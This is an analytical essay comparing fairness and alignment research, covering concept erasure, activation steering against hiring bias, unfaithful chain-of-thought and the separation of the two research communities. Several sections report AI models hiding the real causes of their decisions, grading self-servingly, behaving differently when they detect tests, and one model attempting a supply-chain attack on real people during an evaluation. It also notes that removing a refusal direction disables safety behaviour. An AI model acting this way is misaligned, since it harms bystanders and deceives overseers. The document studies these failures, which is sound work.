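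Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one can be enough. They prove that a linear predictor of a concept can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so when the group averages are equal, its average output is the same for every group. Under a convex loss, spreading outputs around that average can't lower the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.

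Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose each person has a vector of two numbers. The second averages zero and is unrelated to gender, and the first equals the second plus 1 for women and the second minus 1 for men. The group averages differ only in the first number, so a plain projection erases it and turns a woman's vector of (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to remove only the contribution of gender, which gives (2, 2).

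The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that linear predictions are equal on average across groups, as demographic parity requires. The experiment instead measured error rates among people with the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes LEACE's global protection from protection within each class. For example, in a dataset with equal numbers of male and female nurses and surgeons, a feature could be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for everyone else. The feature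 averages zero for both men and women, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet among nurses it reveals each person's gender.

Even without knowing the profession, it can be possible to tell two groups with equal averages apart. If two-thirds of women have a value of −1, one-third have a value of 2 and all men have a value of 0, both groups average zero. But a randomly chosen woman ranks below a man two-thirds of the time, and a rule that checks whether the value is exactly zero identifies everyone's gender. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, use a non-linear classifier to guide the removal of group information. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method could stop every non-linear classifier from recovering it without ruining the data.

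Researchers can also remove information from a model to test how much the model relies on it. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. For one LLaMA model, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older removal method raised the error to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the larger increase to damage to other information, so researchers with only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

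### A profession classifier that had learned gender

All these methods need examples labelled with the concept to be removed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) sought a method for cases where the labels cannot separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one. They were motivated by an alignment problem. When a model is trained from human feedback, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may fit the data equally well, in which case reweighting the data cannot teach the model the difference.

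Their test case was a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier largely learned gender. To find out what it was using, they relied on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few *features* drawn from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a direction, each fᵢ says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it, which is rarely possible for a single neuron. The debiasing method, called SHIFT, then works as follows:

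1. Estimate each feature's indirect effect on the classifier's accuracy and keep the important ones, which form a *circuit*.
2. Inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

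| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, which SHIFT is designed not to need. Removing 55 neurons instead raised the worst group's accuracy only to 41.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove.

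The result is strong, but the problem was small. The language model had 70 million parameters, and the people who inspected the features had designed the test, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Finding an unknown flaw in a reward model would be harder. The autoencoders also fail to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and an unwanted signal could remain there.

Here the citations between the two fields are explicit, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that separated fields can rediscover each other's tools without citing them. Marks and colleagues take the indirect effect from Pearl, cite Vig and colleagues for its use on language models, and list LEACE among earlier ways to remove unwanted concepts. Yonatan Belinkov also links the work, as an author of the gender-bias paper, the paper on stored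 facts and the one on feature circuits.

### Hiring bias that appears in realistic prompts

A year later, Samuel Marks, by then at the AI company Anthropic, studied discrimination again. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate.

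With short, simple prompts, the instruction worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture taken from the careers page. With details from Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in one open model, Mistral Small, and reached 6 to 9 points in leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Asking these three models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the bias.

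Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. For each attribute, they found a direction u from the difference between two groups' average activations, rescaled to account for how much each number varies. During use, they replaced every activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. With b = 0 this is the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. In the earlier example, if b were 0.1, the edit would turn (1, 0) into (0.7, −0.4), whose component along the gender direction is 0.1 instead of zero. The difference can matter in practice, since setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

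The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, yet the edit reduced bias in all the realistic settings, usually to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

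Karvonen and Marks regard the college result as their best evidence that the models were inferring race rather than just responding to the colleges' prestige or location. The result is suggestive, but the edit acts on every word in every layer, so it may also remove other information that lies along the same direction. The result also doesn't explain why a description of a company brings out a bias that the simple prompts did not.

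They place their method in the line of work from word embeddings through LEACE, and also cite studies that steer models for other purposes. One of these studies removes a direction associated with refusing requests, so the model stops refusing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering by removing a direction is a special case of LEACE when the data's entries average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The same operation can therefore make a hiring model fairer or disable a safety behaviour, depending on which direction someone removes.

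### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers hope to monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of bias or bad intent, which would be easier than editing the model's activations. In 2023, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed that a chain of thought can omit the real cause of an answer. On questions from a social-bias benchmark, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. The researchers also found that text suggesting a particular answer could change a model's output without appearing in its reasoning, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts.

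The problem persists in models trained specifically to reason. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes later tests in which such models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the same failure in hiring. They searched three leading models' explanations for references to race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none, although the decisions were biased. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic signal reversed the decision, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the signal's influence in any of these cases.

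A chain of thought may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé is easy enough that the model can decide first and write a plausible justification afterwards. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint that influenced the answer. Similarly, the reasons a model gives for rejecting an applicant may have contributed to the decision. But the applicant's name contributed too, and an auditor who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect it.

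## Where do the two problems part ways?

Karvonen and Marks found bias in hiring decisions because they knew to change the applicants' names and each résumé led to a yes or no they could count. Alignment researchers often have neither a list of things to change nor a single decision to examine, which limits how much the shared tools can help them.

### Knowing what to vary

Most of the shared tools, from swap tests to LEACE, begin with a named variable. In fairness research, most of these variables come from law and history. For instance, American employment law forbids discrimination by race and sex, so an auditor can start with those.

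*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) uses paired prompts, as a fairness audit does, but to look for the influence of a model's own preferences. In one test, coding agents graded answers in a file that credited them to different models, though one model had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to answers credited to more capable models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, also scored answers credited to an older Claude model above those credited to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the model names had affected the grades.

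The researchers could measure this bias because they chose to vary the name. They suspect that similar biases affect tasks with no such feature to vary, such as when a user asks for advice on investing in AI companies. An auditor then has no second version of the question to compare, and may not suspect a bias.

A fairness auditor also knows which output to examine. A lender approves or refuses a loan, whereas an AI agent can do almost anything its software allows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. An audit that checked only a short list of decisions would have missed the attempt.

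Großmann cites a 2026 proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given alignment property, and that no finite set of tests can certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. These are worst-case results and need not apply to narrow problems. For example, a developer who restricts an agent to a list of approved actions has a specification about as definite as a lender's.

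### Systems that recognise a test

COMPAS would have given a defendant the same score whether or not journalists later checked it. Language models may act differently during a test because they can often tell they are in one. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

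A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's own audits measured something closer to behaviour, as cheema (2026) discusses in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators examined the model's internal activations, and a judge scored each transcript. The judge scored 43% of transcripts as ones where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed. The model might have hidden bad behaviour, or it might have taken risks because it assumed that nobody would get hurt.

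*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

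A small experiment on Anthropic's models could fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, though it seems at first to conflict with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a sentence about testing was added to the prompt. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The two results would be consistent because the sentence described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which also hinted at what the test was for. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

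Fairness audits of language models may have the same weakness. A short, artificial prompt about a job applicant can look like a test, which might help explain why adding realistic details to Karvonen and Marks's prompts brought out a bias that short prompts had not. But adding details also changes the prompt in many other ways, which could explain the bias too.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. In one method, researchers show a model a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary conversations and ask it which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 11.25% of the variance in such measurements came from which model had written the ordinary conversations, enough to change the ranking of the models they studied. A question that worked well for one model could do hardly better than chance for another.

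Developers can make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, starts with real conversations from a recent deployment, strips out identifying details, and replays them with the new model. OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors usually can't do this because companies cannot freely share private conversations. ProPublica, by contrast, needed only risk scores and later criminal records to audit COMPAS.

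Bad behaviour in a test still deserves attention, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some test failures come from misreading the test, but this failure is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

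### Trained models that fall short of the optimum

Incentive diagrams describe optimal policies. For a small prediction problem, an auditor can work out the optimal policy and compare the real one with it. The music-student predictor had one input with two possible values, so an auditor could find its best predictions by counting. Nobody can work out the optimal policy for a large language model answering open-ended questions.

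Another of Betley and colleagues' tests shows why this matters. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. If accuracy is the reward, the diagram is

number of spots → accuracy ← estimate ← donation rule

The donation rule has no value of information because it reveals nothing about giraffes. The minimal reduction therefore removes the rule's link to the estimate. Without that link there is no response incentive, so an optimal policy can ignore the rule.

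Most of the models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold would help the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million from Claude Opus 4.6 would trigger the good donation. The estimate in its reasoning started at 54 million, fell to 48 million ("my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed"), then to 41 million, and ended at 36 million.

Either training fell short of the optimum, or it rewarded something not quite the same as accuracy. It is difficult to tell which from the outside. Betley and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may struggle to remove a bias that appears only when someone compares answers to different versions of a prompt, because each reward depends on a single answer. Großmann raises a further possibility, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong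 goal. A correct diagram of the training reward would not show this failure.

The assumption of optimality can also fail in fairness research, as Leino and colleagues showed with classifiers that overuse weak features. It still has some use for language models, since the diagram correctly predicted how MONA would change Gemini's loan decisions. But finding that an objective creates no incentive is weaker evidence about a language model than about a predictor with a few inputs.

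### Competing meanings of alignment

So far "alignment" has stood for one problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three different ideals in the research literature:

- **Task reliability.** The system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness.** The system, in the setting where people use it, does not create, perpetuate or worsen harmful social trends.
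- **Takeover avoidance.** An advanced system does not pursue outcomes that people would not want, least of all by escaping human control.

Most fairness research comes under social judiciousness. A recommender that maximises clicks can be reliable by its developers' standards but fail socially by making users addicted or polarised.

Jha and colleagues also distinguish *harms from incompetence*, such as face recognition misidentifying people with darker skin, from *harms from misdirected competence*, such as an advanced system hiding a dangerous goal until nobody can stop it. Social judiciousness covers both kinds, since a highly persuasive model is also dangerous when someone uses it to manipulate voters.

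From this they argue that a measure that serves one ideal can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Reducing it protects people from misinformation, which helps task reliability and social judiciousness. But it also makes the model more competent, and a model with a dangerous goal could use a more accurate picture of the world to deceive its overseers. Unless developers add specific countermeasures, reducing hallucination may increase the risk of a takeover.

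The last step depends on the model having a dangerous goal in the first place, and Jha and colleagues offer no measurement of how much the risk would rise. A related experiment did find a cost to safety. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, pushed the activations of Llama-3 8B along a direction associated with truthful answers, and measured both its accuracy on a truthfulness test and how often harmful requests succeeded:

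| Strength of the push | Truthful answers | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Strongest | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The paper traces the conflict to attention heads that carry information about both hallucination and refusal. Its training method protects the part of the model's representation responsible for refusals, and it preserved both refusals and usefulness.

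This supports the general claim that making a model more truthful can make it less safe. It is poor evidence for the mechanism that Jha and colleagues describe, though, because the model became less safe by refusing less, and nothing suggests that it became better at deception. The conflict could also be reduced.

The worry about misdirected competence applies to some fairness work, but there is no reason to extend it to all efforts to reduce bias, because better scores on bias tests do not always go with greater general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on bias tests with their general capability. On BBQ questions whose context settles the answer, the correlation was 0.77, so a better score may just reflect a more capable model. On questions whose context leaves the answer open, the correlation was −0.37, and most of the bias tests showed no strong correlation with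 capability.

Jha and colleagues' other cases vary in strength. OpenAI's o3 did better at mathematics than earlier models but hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on questions about people. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement in mathematics caused the increase in hallucination, or the reverse. Training a model to write inoffensive reasoning is a stronger case. Developers may get the text they want while the unwanted behaviour continues with its intent hidden. That would harm both fairness and takeover avoidance, because auditors looking for racial bias or deception would lose evidence.

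### Three replies and how well they work

One of three objections that Jha and colleagues answer is that the disagreements are purely about values, or that a single broad ideal could cover all three meanings. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts. This is persuasive, although people can also agree on the probability and differ over how much present harm to accept to reduce it. They argue less persuasively that no single ideal can contain two aims if a measure helps one and hurts the other. Constrained optimisation routinely combines conflicting aims in one objective, as Safe RLHF did with helpfulness and harmlessness.

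A more modest objection is that conflicts exist but are rare. Jha and colleagues concede that filtering training data and inviting outside evaluators can serve several ideals at once. But they reply that evaluations differ, so an auditor could test for demographic bias when the main worry is whether a model can copy itself, or the other way round. They note that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating the kinds of audit this might require. There is a real risk that auditors will spend their time on the wrong tests, but that doesn't show that reducing bias makes a model more likely to escape control.

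The last objection is that the argument needs data. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers have to distinguish the concepts before they can measure a conflict between them, and they propose two questions for future work. How often do measures that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for deception? And does a model get better at *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in safety tests, as it becomes more aware of its situation? How often the ideals conflict will remain unknown until someone answers these questions.

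### Are these differences only of degree?

Fairness research has many of the difficulties that seem unique to alignment. Fairness researchers, too, cannot always list the relevant groups in advance. Nobody had labelled the children in the cooking photographs, and MaxMin-RLHF has to find its groups by clustering. Großmann adds that even a familiar attribute leaves researchers with much to decide. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, had to judge which gender associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

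Fairness audits can also fail because a company prepares for them. A company that chooses its causal model after building its predictor can make the predictor look counterfactually fair. It can even more easily choose a flattering test. *Safetywashing* criticises Google DeepMind for presenting results as evidence of safety when they came from the BBQ questions that track capability, though it treats this as a mistake rather than deceit.

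Alignment also involves disputes over whose values count, which are familiar to fairness researchers. Jha and colleagues mention the complaint that large companies impose values on language models from the top down. They also treat speculation as a matter of degree, since predicting a system's effects on society takes more guesswork than measuring its accuracy but less than predicting an AI takeover.

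Conflicts between competence and safety also occur within fairness research. Training face recognition on more diverse photographs would help it identify people with darker skin. But if police already watch those people too closely, the improved system would make that surveillance more effective.

This opposing case is convincing for unlisted variables and contested values, but less so for evaluation awareness. A company that games an audit changes its product or evidence beforehand, and investigators can look for records of what it did. A language model may change its behaviour within a single conversation, without anyone at the company having planned it. But this risk depends more on the kind of system than on the field. Someone who audits a language model for racial bias has to worry that the model will recognise the test, while someone who checks whether a simple thermostat works as its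 designers intended has no such worry.

### What follows for each family of tools

| Tools | Assumption that may fail | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive diagrams | Training finds the best policy | Test the trained model as well as analysing its objective |
| Swap tests, invariance penalties and concept removal | Someone can name and label the feature | Use them on suspected features, and don't assume that other features are harmless |
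| Path-specific objectives | Designers can name the state to protect | Where they can't, consider giving no reward for later consequences, as MONA does |
| Limits with a stated confidence | Tests resemble real use | Draw the test cases from real use where possible |
| Models of feedback | The standard for a good outcome stays fixed | Write the standard down before release, and state any later changes |

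The last row reflects a problem that Großmann calls *performative target shift*. An AI system can influence the preferences by which people later judge it, so their approval after release may partly result from that influence.

For constrained training, an assistant that recognises tests can be a more serious problem than an imperfect cost model. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers 4% of the time when it recognises a test and 12% of the time otherwise, and it recognises every test. With 400 test answers, the upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 5.6%, so the assistant passes a 6% limit while real users get harmful answers at twice that limit. Collecting 10,000 test answers would only lower the bound to about 4.3% and make the developers more confident in the wrong figure, because the test answers still wouldn't represent real use.

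The impossibility theorems about error rates do not assume optimal training, so they apply unchanged to safety monitors. If 10% of agents' actions are harmful in one kind of task and 1% in another, and a monitor has the same precision and miss rate in both, Chouldechova's formula implies that the share of harmless actions it flags is 11 times as high in the first. Defendants would have a serious complaint if such a gap existed between groups of them. Developers don't owe harmless computer commands equal treatment, so they may care only about the overall burden of the extra false alarms, unless those alarms delay some users' work more than others'.

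Concept removal may even help auditors deal with models that recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all distinguish evaluation from deployment in at least some layers. An auditor could in principle remove that distinction, as Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender, and then repeat the audit. The labelled examples would have to be chosen carefully. If one model wrote all the examples of ordinary use, the edit might remove traces of that model's style and leave the audited model as able to recognise a test as before.

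## Why have the two communities worked together so little?

The safety paper on path-specific objectives did not cite the earlier fairness methods. Two recent studies measure how common such separation is. Both compare "AI ethics" with "AI safety", which are broader fields than algorithmic fairness and alignment. Ethics also includes research on privacy, labour and misinformation, and safety includes topics such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

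### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied co-authorship. The researchers searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. The researchers then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same community.

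They describe those people as working exclusively on safety or on ethics, which cannot be right, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had papers with terms from both lists. A network of such specialists would also have no links between the two sides. A joint paper counts towards both authors' records, so someone who had only ever used safety terms could not have written one with someone who had only ever used ethics terms.

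The other published percentages suggest how the mixed authors were counted. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the sides, there were about 277 among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stayed on one side. These figures fit together only if there were just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to one side, by a rule they do not state. Many of the links "within safety" may therefore involve people who also work on ethics.

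Some of the 83.1% also comes from the method, because co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together. For example, two researchers might choose every topic by coin toss, writing one paper together and two more each separately. If the majority of a person's three papers decides their label, each has a 75% chance of getting the same label as the joint paper, so their labels match 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Roytburg and Miller show that 83.1% would be very unlikely if labels were shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in agreement.

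They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract refers to 5% of papers instead of authors.) With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect the others in any such network.

The share of researcher pairs within five steps of each other is better evidence of a gap. It was 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, who were therefore slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers.

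Jha and colleagues cite the study as evidence about citations, but it says nothing about whether researchers read and use the other field's work.

### Who discusses the other field's ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say. Their ethics collection is everything published at the field's two main conferences since 2018, 1,775 papers. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, 1,780 papers in all. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high:

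| | Little combination | Much combination |
|---|---|---|
| **Little engagement** | 3,373 papers (95.4%) | 72 papers |
| **Much engagement** | 32 papers | 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 59 papers in the last cell "critical bridging". The 32 papers beside them mostly attack the other field's framing, and the 72 above them present both sets of concerns without discussing the disagreements.

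The exact counts are uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They also checked only 100 of the papers in the largest group, and if 1% of that group were in fact bridges, there would be another 34. But even twice as many bridges would make up only 3% of the total. A simpler count also suggests that the two fields have little contact, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

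It is harder to say whether 95.4% is unusual. Most papers in any specialty don't discuss disputes in neighbouring fields, and neither study compares ethics and safety with another pair of fields.

The scoring also misses much of what matters for shared tools, because a paper that uses the other field's techniques "purely as methodology" gets a low score for combination. Work such as Ramesh and colleagues' paper on group DRO can therefore move a method between fields and still count as disengaged.

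The 59 papers that connect the two fields are mostly about values. About 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, compared with about 10% each among the disengaged papers. A typical paper examines whose values a safety method, such as reward modelling, should encode. None deals with robustness against attacks, a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers.

Fairness follows a similar pattern. Nearly half of the bridging papers discuss discrimination and related harms, a larger share than among disengaged papers. But methods for measuring or reducing unfairness are somewhat less common in the bridging papers, although that difference could be due to chance. Researchers who write bridging papers seem to take up the other field's concerns more readily than its mathematics.

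Because the two communities rarely work together, practical questions remain unanswered, such as how their safeguards interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose studying this, and they cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.

### The charge of distraction

Many ethics researchers believe that talk of future catastrophe takes attention and money from people whom AI already harms. Gebru (2022) accused effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, of "driving the research agenda" in AI, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown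 Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". A *Nature* editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recalls being asked to stop discussing catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". Bengio replies that nobody asks people to stop talking about climate change for the sake of the campaign against child labour, and adds that threats to human rights also deserve more attention than they get.

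The best experimental evidence supports Bengio, at least for the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to some of their 10,800 American and British participants. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. There was a hint of distraction in one of the three experiments, where participants who saw those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. A larger experiment found no such drop.

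In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk leads politicians to legislate for the future and neglect the present. They answer that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They find the charge largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harm may want to remove biased material from training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute.

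None of this tests the charge as it applies to research budgets and careers, which matters most for collaboration. Even if readers can worry about both problems at once, a funder can't spend the same money on both.

Even if the charge is false, it could also keep the two communities apart, because researchers who think a neighbouring field does harm are unlikely to propose a joint project. The papers offer some evidence of this. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, but only 1.5% of ethics papers do. Since confrontation is so rare, if resentment explains the separation, it does so mainly by making researchers avoid each other.

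Safety researchers have also given ethics researchers reasons not to work with them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records complaints that people in alignment dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, classed fairness, accountability and transparency as "non-safety issues", though it added that they could later become relevant to human survival.

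Some alignment researchers had a more tactical reason for keeping their distance from fairness research. Paul Christiano worried that if companies used alignment methods to make very cautious chatbots, people annoyed by the chatbots would turn against alignment itself. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepts that worry but denies that existential safety and near-term work are separate.

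### Is structural critique too hard to implement?

Alignment researchers complain in turn that ethics research describes what is wrong with society but not what engineers should change in the model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument": a demand for justice or inclusion may be right and still give no guidance on how to train a model.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp see the preference for formal problems as part of the trouble. They say mathematical frameworks push other moral views aside "not because they are less valid, but because they are less mathematically tractable".

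Both complaints describe a real problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to causal diagrams of race, for instance, doesn't give engineers a loss function to optimise. But algorithmic fairness is the part of ethics research that is already mathematical, and engineers can enforce criteria such as equalised odds with free software. If difficulty of implementation were the main barrier, collaboration should be most common in fairness research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead found the connections between the two communities in arguments about values, where fairness methods were if anything scarcer. The scoping argument may therefore explain why alignment engineers ignore sociologists, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they ignore fairness theorists who are solving the same constrained optimisation problem.

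### Venues, preprints and money

Ethics research has its own peer-reviewed conferences, while much new safety work first appears as preprints and posts on forums such as LessWrong. Someone who follows only one of these channels will miss a lot of what the other field does. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints when they measured collaboration between the two fields, so they missed any that never reached a conference.

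Separate conferences cannot be the whole explanation, because 77% of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's data come from general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where both communities publish. The DeepMind papers on path-specific effects show that sharing an employer is not enough to bring the two together either.

Funding is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research. They give no comparable total for ethics, so the size of the imbalance is unclear from this figure. According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, ethics researchers also see alignment as better organised and better at recruiting students, while some in alignment dispute that there is an imbalance in resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study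 funding, but think that it and other political and economic pressures may be the main drivers of open confrontation. Testing this would require comparing the funders of the 59 bridging papers with those of the rest.

### What counts as evidence of a risk

A fairness audit usually starts from harm that has already happened, such as the false-positive rates in ProPublica's data, but no such data exist for an AI takeover. Jha and colleagues suggest that people who study where AI is heading have to speculate, because they expect today's failures to be temporary. Ethics researchers may accept that theories about racism or patriarchy are needed to see present harm, and still regard a takeover as science fiction.

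The sharpest form of this dispute concerns expected value. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, then lowering its probability by one in a million is worth a million lives, more than almost anything else a policy could achieve. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability in this calculation comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, rather than from observed frequencies, as with coin tosses. They also object that the calculation leaves out rights, which they think other people's gains cannot simply outweigh. They write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such frameworks dominate.

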